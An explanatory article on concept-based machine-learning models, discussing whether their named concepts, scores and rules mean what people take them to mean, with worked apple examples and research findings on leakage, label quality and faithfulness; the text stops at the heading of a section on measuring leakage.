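# Checking that a model's concepts and rules mean what people take them to mean

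## What a model claims when it names its concepts and rules

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer using properties that people have names for. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates whether the wings are black or the beak is long, then works out the species from those estimates. An ordinary neural network goes straight from the pixels to the species through layers of unnamed numbers, so a person has little to inspect to learn why the answer was "crow". A concept-based model can print its reasons, which people can use to find and correct errors or check a decision against the law.

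Researchers had built versions of this design for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but neural networks without named concepts soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design by showing that a network could work through named concepts and still perform almost as well as an ordinary one on two tasks, grading arthritis in knee x-rays and identifying bird species. Developers have since applied the approach to language models.

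The reasons a model gives are only as reliable as the words in them. Inside the model, "round" is one number among many that a person labeled. The label doesn't guarantee that the number is closely related to roundness, or that changing the number would change the model's answer.

### From photograph to printed reason

A model might decide whether a photograph shows an apple by using two concepts, "round" and "small". A neural network called the concept encoder takes the photograph as a list of pixel values and turns it into a score for each concept. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an object that is round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3. A score like this, between 0 and 1, is a truth degree when people read it as how true the statement "this is round" is.

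The label predictor then turns the scores into an answer. It may compute a weighted sum, pass the scores through another small network, or apply a logical rule such as "if it is round and small, it is an apple". Textbook logic handles only true and false, so a rule applied to scores needs arithmetic in place of "and". Barbiero and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for this object. If the model answers "apple" only when the result is above 0.5, it does not call this object an apple. A smaller object gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the model does call it an apple, and the screen shows "apple, because round (0.9) and small (0.8)".

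Koh and colleagues write the model as ŷ = f(g(x)), where x is the input, g the concept encoder, f the label predictor and ŷ the answer. The input can affect the answer only through the concept scores g(x), hence the name "concept bottleneck model". Newer designs loosen this restriction slightly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) sets out a general scheme in which the encoder may produce a list of numbers for each concept. A separate scoring function reduces each list to the single score that a person reads, but the label predictor uses the full lists, so the 0.9 on the screen summarizes what the label predictor received.

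### Three ways to train it, and one way to correct it

Training needs photographs labelled with both a person's judgement on each concept and the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these labelled photographs.

In independent training the two parts never meet until the model is in use. The encoder learns to predict the human concept labels from photographs, and the label predictor learns to predict the answer from the human labels themselves. Our apple predictor would learn from clean ones and zeros and then, in use, receive 0.9 and 0.8. Sequential training removes that mismatch: the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's actual scores, mistakes included. In joint training both parts learn at once, by minimising a weighted sum:

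error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter during training. As λ shrinks towards zero, the model becomes an ordinary neural network with a narrow layer, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential version.

On the birds (200 species, 112 attributes such as wing colour), joint training had the lowest error of the three methods, at 19.9%, against 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. The ordinary network's error was 17.5%. On the knees the differences were small, and all three bottleneck models had a slightly lower average error than the ordinary one. Joint training did better on the birds because it lets the encoder distort its concept scores in whatever way helps the answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports a test with a single concept in the bottleneck. The jointly trained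 model picked up information about the answer beyond the concept's own value, which researchers call leakage, while the other two did about as well as a predictor that received the true concept.

All three versions allow an intervention, in which a person replaces a concept score with a value they choose and the model recomputes the answer. Say the object that scored 0.9 and 0.3 is an apple photographed from very close. Someone who notices this sets "small" to 1, the product becomes 0.9, and the answer changes to "apple". When Koh and colleagues put in radiologists' values for two of the ten x-ray concepts, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. They stress that an intervention changes only a number in the model, not the patient's condition. Correcting the "swelling" score can make the model's grade more accurate even if swelling goes along with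 arthritis without causing it.

Interventions can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the x-rays with λ at only 0.01, putting in the true concept values slightly increased its error. The label predictor had learned to rely on the model's own way of encoding the concepts, which a radiologist's correct values did not follow. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports more generally that joint training improves accuracy before any intervention but makes interventions less effective.

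### Four claims in one line

Anyone who presents "Apple, because round (0.9) and small (0.8)" as a model's explanation claims that the names fit the concepts, the degrees are right, "and" works the way a reader expects, and the answer depends on what the explanation states. Any of these claims can be false even when the answer is correct.

If every round object in the training photographs is red, and nothing else is, an encoder that detects redness will agree with every human label for "round". It will give our apple 0.9 for "round" and the answer will be right, but the score will measure redness. More photographs of the same sort will not expose the error. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that models relying on such coincidences can still have high concept accuracy on skewed test data. A model that learns from the rule and the answers alone, without concept labels, has even less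 to tie its names to their meanings. It could store smallness under "round" and roundness under "small" without changing any answer, because 0.9 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.9. This is a simple case of what researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

Scores can be wrong in degree without any such confusion. A crab apple that everyone would readily call small might get only 0.6 for "small". With 0.9 for "round", the product is 0.54, just enough for "apple", so the answer is right but the line understates how small the fruit is. Barbiero and colleagues doubt that a single score means much and think the order of scores matters instead. If a person judges one object rounder than another, the model's scores should agree. They tested this on three vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together and which researchers often use to produce concept labels without human annotators. They took a picture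 of a handwritten digit, made copies with increasing amounts of red, and checked which of two copies each model rated redder. The models' answers differed from one another in most cases and were far from the true order. Two of the models could change their answer when the same two pictures were swapped. The test was small, covering one colour on one kind of picture, but redness is about as simple as concepts get. The researchers could still recover the order perfectly from the model with the most errors, by using its own image encoder to match each picture to the nearest in a series of reference pictures sorted by redness.

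Connectives such as "and" and "not" are easier to overlook because their meaning seems obvious. Suppose the rule for "apple" is written as "round and small", but the label predictor actually adds the two scores and answers "apple" when the sum exceeds 1. Our apple scores 1.7, which is consistent with the written rule. But a dinner plate with 0.95 for "round" and 0.1 for "small" scores 1.05, so the predictor labels it an apple too. Even if the predictor does multiply the scores, the results can differ from ordinary logic. When "round" is 0.9, "round and round" scores 0.81, so repeating a statement weakens it. If "not" means subtracting from 1, "round and not round" scores 0.09 instead of 0. Another common reading of "and" takes the smaller of the two scores, which keeps "round and round" at 0.9 but gives "round and not round" 0.1. Barbiero and colleagues therefore include operators, along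 with names like "round", among the symbols that must mean the same thing in the model as they do to the user.

The last claim is that the answer depends on the concepts. Suppose a network has two separate outputs, one for the concept scores and one for the answer, and the answer really comes from the leaves and branches behind the fruit. The explanation "this is an apple because it is round and small" is then false, even if the object is a small, round apple. Koh and colleagues point out that changing a concept score in such a network does not change the answer. They also describe a halfway case, a bottleneck with a side channel that lets the input reach the answer by a second route. The side channel helps when the listed concepts leave out something important, but it makes it impossible to intervene cleanly on one concept. Barbiero and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowing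 how the network is connected. If turning the apple upside down or changing the background changes no concept score, the answer should not change either.

### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Two words help to keep these failures apart. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Neither is the same as accuracy, which concerns whether the answer, or a concept score, matches the truth. (The vocabulary invites mix-ups here. Espinosa Zarlenga uses "task fidelity" and "concept fidelity" for the accuracy of answers and of concept scores, and keeps both apart from "intervenability", which is whether answers improve as people put in true concepts.)

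The apple model can produce most combinations of plausibility, faithfulness and correctness. If it correctly identifies an apple from the branches in the background, the explanation "because round and small" is plausible but unfaithful. "Because there are branches behind it" would be faithful, but few people would accept it as a reason. If a red rubber ball scores 0.9 and 0.8 on those two concepts and the model calls it an apple, the explanation "because round and small" is faithful and sensible, but the answer is wrong.

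Barbiero and colleagues looked for plausible but unfaithful explanations in chain-of-thought, the reasoning that language models write alongside their answers. They had the model Qwen2.5 give predictions with such reasoning, then measured which tiny changes to its input representation shifted the prediction and how far the same changes shifted the explanation. The scores were consistently above 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that the explanation covers everything that moves the prediction and 1 means that it covers none of it. The test involved one model and very small changes, so it does not settle what would happen to the answer if someone rewrote the reasoning entirely.

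For comparison, they ran the same measure on Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 human-labelled concepts and a further 101,000 unlabelled ones. They removed the unlabelled concepts from the computation, and the score then dropped below 0.1 once they counted the 500 or so most active labelled concepts. Because of that removal, the score does not measure how much of the full model's output passes through the unlabelled concepts. They also say that an explanation with 500 reasons is hard for anyone to use.

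### Taking the names away

AI researchers have worried about misleading names for half a century. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of bad habits in AI research, including his own. One was the "wishful mnemonic", which Paine (2009), in a review also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains as a label that a programmer takes from what a program ought to do, whatever it actually does. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is, in McDermott's phrase, "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, described four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, and the lecture slides of Mitchell (2022) list the lure of wishful mnemonics third.

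McDermott proposed replacing the suggestive names with meaningless symbols to see whether the programmer still admired the system. His example came from a semantic network, a diagram of terms joined by relations, which recorded that happiness is a state of mind: IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If the second term is changed to G1073, he wrote, the statement "looks much more dubious". *Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences, quotes the passage and goes further by replacing every name. In its version, nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers, because the deleted English names can't be recovered from the symbols that remain.

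If the concepts in the apple rule are renamed in the same way, it becomes "if G1 and G2, then apple". Every score and answer stays the same, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the words. But the apple model's encoder ties G1 to photographs, whereas the terms in McDermott's network weren't tied to anything outside it. People who have never seen G1's original name can therefore look at objects that score high and low on it and guess what it tracks. The original name, "round", is justified if they guess "round" but not if they guess "red".

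*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) uses a second language model to judge how well a concept's label fits. The judge receives the label, a one-sentence description and the words or word fragments most strongly tied to the concept inside the model, and it rates the fit from 1 to 5. This is much cheaper than asking people to guess the label from the words. But because the judge is given the label, it could accept one that it would never have guessed from the words alone. Even a 5 is evidence only about the name, not about degrees, connectives or dependence.

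Researchers disagree about what would justify a developer in labelling a score "round". Some define a concept by its labelled examples, so the score is right when it matches people's labels on photographs the model hasn't seen before. Others are stricter and require the score to carry information about roundness and nothing else, however well it matches the labels. A third group defines a concept by the effects of changing it, so enlarging the apple should lower the score for "small", and correcting a score should change the model's answer accordingly. Researchers who build models around logic expect "round" and "small" to get their meaning from their role in making the rules true. Still others judge whether the meaning got across only by what readers believe about the model after reading its explanation.

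## The view that a concept means what its labelled examples say

People learn what "round" means largely from things that others call round, and a developer can use the same kind of examples to test a model. People label photographs that the model has never seen, and the developer checks whether the model's scores for "round" agree with their labels. On this view, calling a score "round" means only that it agrees with those labels. Koh and colleagues applied the same idea in their concept bottleneck, training each score to match one human label.

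This view has much in its favour. The evidence is public, so anyone with the photographs, the labels and the model can get the same figure, and anyone who doubts a label can look at the picture. The test is also easy to repeat, because one set of labels works for every model and testers don't have to examine a model's internals or settle what meaning is. Critics of the view accept agreement with the labels as a minimum. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, find it insufficient but still call it the most natural requirement. A model that detects a necktie where there is none gives a poor explanation even when its answer is right.

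### Counting agreement

The simplest measure is concept accuracy, the share of yes-or-no judgements about concepts on which the model and the labels agree. Testers turn the model's score for a concept into a yes or no by picking a cut-off, often 0.5. The measure misleads when most concepts are absent from most pictures. The bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used come from a collection called CUB, whose annotators could tick any of 312 attributes. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) shows a photograph of a Brewer blackbird with 28 of them ticked. A detector that answered "absent" every time would agree with 91% of the labels for that photograph.

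Precision and recall reveal such a detector. Precision is the share of the concepts marked present that are present, and recall is the share of the present concepts that the model finds, which would be zero here. Both depend on the cut-off, whereas ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. ROC-AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen picture with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen picture without it, so 1 is perfect and random scores get about 0.5. A detector that gives 0.4 and 0.3 to two round objects and 0.2 and 0.1 to two flat ones has a ROC-AUC of 1, although its concept accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is only 50%.

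### From yes and no to more and less

ROC-AUC compares round things with things that are not round. It leaves open whether a model can tell a round thing from a rounder one, which is what a score between 0 and 1 seems to offer. Barbiero and colleagues test exactly that. Whenever a person judges that some change makes an object rounder, the model's score for "round" must rise. Write z for the object, g·z for the object after the change, h for the person's score and c for the model's. Then, for every object z:

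if h(g·z) > h(z), then c(g·z) > c(z)

To measure how badly a model breaks this rule, they turn it into a quantity that should be zero:

1[Δh > 0] × γ(Δc) = 0

Here Δh and Δc are the changes in the person's score and the model's. The first factor is 1 if the person's score went up and 0 otherwise. The second, γ, is a penalty that is zero when the model's score rises and gets larger the further it falls. Because an object's properties, such as an apple's roundness, can't be changed on demand, any two objects that a person ranks can stand in for "before" and "after".

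Suppose a person ranks a pear, an apple and an orange from least to most round, and a model scores them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The ordinal test penalises any drop in score from a less round fruit to a rounder one by the size of the drop. The score rises from pear to orange and from apple to orange, but falls by 0.1 from pear to apple, so the penalty is 0.1. If people would label all three fruits "round", concept accuracy is perfect and ROC-AUC never compares them with each other, so only the ordinal test detects the mistake. Scores of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would pass the test, because Barbiero and colleagues treat the size of a rise as a convention, like a choice of units, though this is disputed.

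Their experiment with red digits applied this test where they knew the right order in advance, because they had added the red themselves. CLIP, one of the three models, turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers in a shared space. It scored each copy of the digit by the similarity between that copy and the word "red". Moondream2 and Qwen2 can answer questions, so the researchers showed them two copies side by side, asked three times which was redder and took the majority answer. Swapping the copies could change these two models' verdicts but not CLIP's, because CLIP scores each copy alone. Barbiero and colleagues present the verdicts as heatmaps, without error counts, and say only that Moondream2 did worst.

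Sorted reference pictures, or prototypes, repaired Moondream2's ranking without retraining. Its image encoder evidently registers redness well enough, and the trouble probably arises when the rest of the model turns that into an answer. The repair fits the labelled-examples view, since a set of sorted examples fixed the concept, but someone had to know the right order already to sort them.

### Labels without people

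Collecting human labels is expensive, so developers of "label-free" concept bottlenecks avoid it. They typically give a language model the class names and ask it for a list of useful concepts. A vision-language model then estimates how strongly each training picture shows each concept, and the bottleneck learns from those estimates. Agreement between the bottleneck's scores and the estimates is useful only if the estimates match people's judgments.

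Debole and colleagues checked this on three collections that already had trusted labels. On CUB, Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in pictures from a written description, had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On photographs of celebrities, the best labeller had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On computer-drawn shapes, the most precise labeller had a precision of only 0.32 and a recall of 0.30, even though the concepts were as simple as colour and shape. The researchers suspect that the drawings were too unlike the labellers' training pictures. They didn't test larger models, which might do better, because developers rarely use them for this job given their cost.

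Bottlenecks trained on such labels can still give good answers. On the drawn shapes, the task was to say whether a picture showed a red pill. A label-free bottleneck that learned from CLIP scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.99 for a bottleneck trained on the trusted labels. The ROC-AUC for its concepts was 0.31, against 0.99. On the birds, the F1 scores were 0.68 and 0.69, while the ROC-AUCs for the concepts were 0.25 and 0.91. ROC-AUCs below 0.5 are odd, because scores unrelated to the concept should land near 0.5, so the gap between the models is safer to rely on than the exact figures.

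CLIP may have trouble partly because it responds to what usually appears with a concept. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares CLIP's scores for pictures with a concept and pictures without it. CLIP often scored the pictures without the concept higher, with failure rates of 40–50%.

The harm that wrong labels do depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied bottlenecks that developers add to an existing network without changing it. They used artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept. For each source of concept labels, they measured concept accuracy and then the accuracy of the answers from two label predictors. The first was trained and could adapt to whatever scores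 it received. The second applied a fixed, correct rule from concepts to answers, so it could succeed only if the scores measured the concepts they were named after.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Answers with a trained predictor | Answers with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, but on very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
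| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor hid every fault. Random errors did almost no damage because they cancel out over many pictures, but errors with a pattern do not cancel out. If a labeller reports a boat whenever it detects water, the bottleneck learns a "boat" concept that means water.

The last row also shows that high concept accuracy can be misleading. The bottleneck trained on Grounding DINO's labels got 85% of its concept judgements right but barely beat guessing among 36 classes. Grounding DINO had trouble detecting these concepts at all, and "absent" was usually the right answer because any one object lacks most of them. Training on DINOv3's labels led to much lower concept accuracy but far more usable concepts.

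The third row shows how much accuracy depends on which pictures the labels belong to. The bottleneck in that row was 98% accurate on pictures like the ones it had learned from. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the new pictures. They train a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. In their tests, the more easily the classifier separated the sets, the more concept errors there were, with a correlation above 0.9. Their measure of patterned errors was less helpful. Taken alone, it ranked Grounding DINO as the best of the three labellers, although they intend it to be read together with the size of the errors.

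### Right answers from nonsense words

If a trained predictor can reach 100% accuracy on bad concepts, its accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts mean what their names say. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept list of a label-free bottleneck with random strings such as "yeoxs", and in another run with words from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. The model still recognised over 85% of pictures in ImageNet100, a set with 100 classes.

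The explanation is algebraic. Let v be the list of numbers that the underlying network computes for a picture. Many label-free bottlenecks multiply v by one table of weights, A, to get the concept scores, and multiply those by a second table, B, to get the answer. The answer is B(Av), which equals (BA)v. Since BA is also a table of weights, the whole model is equivalent to one with no concepts. When Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept encoder, so that the two tables could no longer be combined, nonsense concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points. The model was still far above the 1% accuracy of guessing.

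Schmalwasser and colleagues found much the same when they replaced the named concepts with random combinations of the network's internal numbers. On CIFAR-100, another standard image dataset, bottlenecks with named concepts did only marginally better than bottlenecks with the same number of random combinations. Given enough random combinations, a predictor can recover the original numbers and use those instead of the "concepts".

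Sometimes the labelling procedure lets a concept's labels reveal the class. In one popular design, the labeller looks for a concept only in pictures of the classes for which someone listed it. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that when phrases like "bird pizza" replaced the concept names, the model could still identify a bird from one or two of them, because a positive label for "bird pizza" already revealed the class.

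A defender of labelled examples can accept all of this, because nobody has labelled pictures for "yeoxs" and so there are no labels to compare the score with. The controls count against developers who report the accuracy of the answers and let readers assume that the concepts are sound.

Panousis and Marcos measured both on the same bird photographs. Their models select a limited number of concepts for each picture and answer from those alone. The model with the most accurate answers used CLIP's similarities and got 83.2% of the species right, but its precision was 0.153, meaning that about 85% of the concepts it relied on were not among the picture's labels. A model whose detectors had learned from human labels got 77.5% of the species right with a precision of 0.538. Concept accuracy could miss such differences. Two models that selected their concepts by the same method scored 88.2% and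 89.6% on it, although their precision was 0.175 and 0.474.

The paper's Clarity score is the harmonic mean of the answers' accuracy, the precision and the share of concepts left unused. A harmonic mean is a kind of average that is pulled towards the lowest value. The CLIP-based model scores 0.832, 0.153 and 0.837 on these measures, which gives it a Clarity of 0.33, where an ordinary average would give 0.61. The model trained on human labels has a Clarity of 0.72.

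To test whether Clarity matches people's reactions, Panousis and Marcos showed 50 participants the concepts that models had used to classify 30 pictures and asked how likely each classification was to be right. Average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone. These correlations were calculated across models, and the published significance levels correspond to only eight models, so there is little evidence that Clarity predicts trust better than precision.

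Annotators' mistakes may also account for some of the "wrong" concepts. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 attributes in CUB and found that where a species was listed as having an attribute, the labels for its individual photographs agreed only 57.5% of the time. Sometimes the leg or belly is out of view, but annotators also miss attributes that are visible, and when a model correctly detects one of these, precision counts it as an error. This lowers every model's precision and is unlikely to explain the large gap between the models.

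### Names for features found afterwards

Researchers who study language models often work in the opposite direction, looking for features inside a finished model and then naming them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes a model's internal activity using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because there are tens of thousands of features, a second language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of it. To score the description, a language model uses it to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages activate the feature. The description scores well if it lets the model predict these examples correctly.

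Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the method on copies of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in which random numbers replaced the learned ones. Descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as descriptions from the originals, especially in the larger models. In a further control, the researchers fed the model fresh random numbers for each word every time it appeared, and the scores dropped to nearly chance, so the scoring was not simply lenient. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related result for autoencoders whose features had to stay close to their random starting points. Their descriptions scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

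The descriptions of the random models may be correct. Even a random model preserves some information about which word it is processing, so one of its features can respond to a single word, and "active on this word" is then a true description. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few words, while features in the later layers of the trained models were less tied to particular words. A high score is therefore fair evidence that a name fits its examples, but not that the model learned the concept in training or uses it to reach an answer.

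### Matching the labels by another route

The main objection to this view is that a detector can match the labels by detecting something that accompanies the concept, as with the redness detector that passes for "round" when all the round objects are red. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* raised this objection in 2021, soon after Koh and colleagues revived the design. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, for pictures in which the model had predicted the concept correctly. The score for "wing pattern" depended on the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" did not highlight the leg. But Margeloiu and colleagues also wrote that existing saliency methods might be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks.

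Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a bird species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A model that recognises a blue jay can therefore list a blue jay's attributes without examining any of them, and it will be right on ordinary test photographs.

Bader and colleagues tested whether models detect an attribute or infer it from the species. They used an image generator to make pictures of 33 species with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that detects the crown's colour should report yellow, while one that infers it from the species should report blue. One bottleneck that was 96.7% accurate on the usual photographs detected the new attribute in 40.8% of the altered pictures and still reported the old one in 48.4%. The best bottleneck reached 45.7% on the new attribute, while people reached 94.0%. Training on separate labels for each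 photograph did not help. Models might also make errors because the pictures are artificial, but the researchers had kept only species that a classifier trained on real photographs recognised every time in generated ones.

Those who favour labelled examples can reply that the usual test pictures were badly chosen, and that the altered birds, which are labelled examples too, exposed the fault without another theory of what a concept is. The fault may also be avoidable. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that detectors rely on irrelevant parts of a picture when the labels are inaccurate or when concepts always appear together. In its experiments on artificial and real pictures, detectors learned to use the relevant parts once the labels were accurate and the concepts appeared separately often enough.

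The ordinal test also depends on which pairs of objects are compared. Sanding a cube into a ball without changing its colour should raise the score for "round". The redness detector's score would not rise, so a strict test would catch it. But if the rounder object in every pair is also the redder one, the detector passes.

The reply is sound, but building such a test takes a lot of work, and the view was attractive because it required little. Bader and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of 1,485 combinations of bird and attribute, filtered them by machine, had people check samples, and kept 38,400. Even then, such a test can reveal reliance only on cues that its designers thought to separate from the concept. A detector that relies on a cue still present alongside the concept in every test picture will get a perfect score.

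## The view that a concept score must carry that concept and nothing else

A score that agrees with its concept's labels contains information about that concept, but it may also contain other information that a label predictor can use. A stricter view therefore requires the score for "round" to follow roundness and respond to nothing else in the picture. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that ordinary training does not impose this requirement. Training rewards the model's internal representation of a concept for being sufficient to predict that concept, and a representation that encoded the entire photograph would be sufficient.

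### Turning one knob at a time

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) starts with a person and a machine observing the same picture. The person sorts what they see into concepts they have names for, and the machine turns the picture into numbers. The person can understand the machine's explanations only if they can use the name of one of their own concepts for one of the machine's numbers without changing what the name means.

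Suppose the person has a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the machine's scores. Turning the size knob changes the size of the pictured apple but not its shape or colour. If only one score changes, and it consistently rises or consistently falls as the apple grows, the person can name that score "size" and predict how it will change next time. If several scores change erratically, the person has no name that fits any of them.

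Marconato and colleagues call the machine's scores aligned when each one can be written as

M = μ(G, N)

where M is the score, G is the one human concept it belongs to, and N is random noise unrelated to anything else. They add two conditions. The no-mixing condition says that as long as G stays fixed, M stays the same even when someone forces other properties to change. The one-direction condition says that, averaged over the noise, M always rises or always falls as G increases.

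The redness detector that passes for "round" breaks the no-mixing condition because its score drops if someone paints the apple green without changing its shape. This is true even though red and round coincide in every available photograph, because the condition concerns what would happen if someone changed the colour. For the same reason, aligned scores may still be correlated. If most round things are red, aligned scores for "round" and "red" will rise and fall together across photographs.

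The one-direction condition rules out scores that hold the right information in a scrambled form. Suppose a score depends only on size and is 0.3 for cherries, 0.9 for apples and 0.1 for melons. It mixes in no other concept, yet nobody could guess from these values what a slightly larger apple would score. The condition resembles the ordinal test of Barbiero and colleagues, but it also accepts a score that consistently runs backwards. Someone who only sees "round (0.1)" printed beside a perfect sphere would miss the reversal, though a person with knobs would soon notice it.

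Some concepts affect one another. Heating metal changes its colour, so heating it should change both the temperature and colour scores, while painting it should change only the colour score. A model may also store several human concepts jointly, for example by recording position as a distance and an angle instead of left-right and up-down. Marconato and colleagues allow such mixing within a group of related concepts if a person can still anticipate the changes. They doubt that anyone could do so if a model mixed the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky, and they leave it to user studies to determine what people can anticipate in general.

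This makes alignment a relation between a model and a particular person. A doctor may have a concept for "intraepithelial" that a patient lacks, so a score for that concept could be aligned for the doctor but meaningless to the patient.

The definition is hard to apply directly because ordinary photographs have no controls for changing one feature at a time. Researchers can build such controls into computer-generated pictures, and the altered bird images of Bader and colleagues come close to changing only one feature of a realistic image. For most models, researchers rely on measurements that need only the scores, the concept labels and the answers.

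### The information in a score

Those measurements look for leakage, which is information in a score beyond what its concept carries. Mutual information expresses how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone waiting for the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A reliable witness removes all of it, so the mutual information between the witness's report and the toss is one bit. A report on some unrelated toss removes none, so its mutual information is zero. In symbols,

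I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

where H(B) is the uncertainty about B and H(B | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning A.

A concept normally gives some information about the answer, since knowing that a fruit is small makes "apple" more likely than "melon". Leakage is the excess over that amount. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms. In task leakage, a model's score Ĉ for a concept carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does:

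I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept carries more information about another concept than the two true concepts carry about each other:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The terms are not entirely settled. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes task leakage as I(Y; X | C) > 0, meaning that the input X has information about the answer Y that the concepts C lack. Espinosa Zarlenga calls that an incomplete concept set, and a dataset can have one before anyone trains a model on it.

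A small example shows how much a score can leak while matching every label. Suppose half of all fruit is round, half is ripe, and roundness has nothing to do with ripeness. The concept C is "round" and the answer Y is "ripe", so the two behave like independent fair coins. An encoder gives these scores for "round":

| Round (C) | Ripe (Y) | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
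| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100% and the ROC-AUC is 1. A fruit has a 50% chance of being ripe whether or not it is round, so I(C; Y) is zero. But every fruit with a score of 0.9 or 0.2 is ripe and every fruit with 0.8 or 0.1 is unripe, so I(Ĉ; Y) is one bit. A label predictor that learns this pattern is always right, and the screen might show "ripe, because round (0.9)". A reader would take the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 for a slight difference in roundness or confidence, when it is the difference between ripe and unripe round fruit.

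The predictor needs some flexibility to use this fully, because the right answer alternates between unripe and ripe as the score rises. But a single cut-off between 0.1 and 0.2 still gives 75% accuracy. The score also fails the no-mixing condition, because it changes from 0.9 to 0.8 when a round fruit's ripeness changes but its shape stays the same.

Rounding removes the leak. Both 0.9 and 0.8 become 1, and both 0.2 and 0.1 become 0, so the rounded score equals the true concept. It carries no information about ripeness, so no predictor can do better than 50%.

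### Leaks that nobody trained for

This also happens in real models, though less neatly. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the pictures, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", and a predictor given those values could only guess. A predictor given the model's concept scores was right 69% of the time.

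The encoder had learned its two concepts before anyone trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones, so nothing in its training had rewarded it for storing that distinction. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score reflects how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and these differences help the predictor tell odd from even. Leakage can therefore arise without joint training, which earlier researchers had blamed for it.

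Joint training can make it much worse. In another experiment, the correct answer was "yes" when at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of the numbers. A predictor given the true values of those two concepts had a ROC-AUC of 0.875, the highest possible with them. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the sign of the third number with a ROC-AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent.

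Marconato and colleagues describe a leak that appears only on pictures unlike those used in training. An encoder learned the shape and size of a white figure that was always in the centre of the image. When the figure later appeared closer to one of two opposite corners, the shape and size scores helped to predict which corner it was. A test on the original pictures could not have found this leak because the figure's position never varied.

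They also prove that aligned scores cannot leak in this way. An aligned score depends only on its own concept and on unrelated noise, so it can't help predict an answer that has nothing to do with that concept. But a score can leak nothing without being aligned, as with a score stuck at 0.5 or the scrambled size score.

### Measuring the surplus

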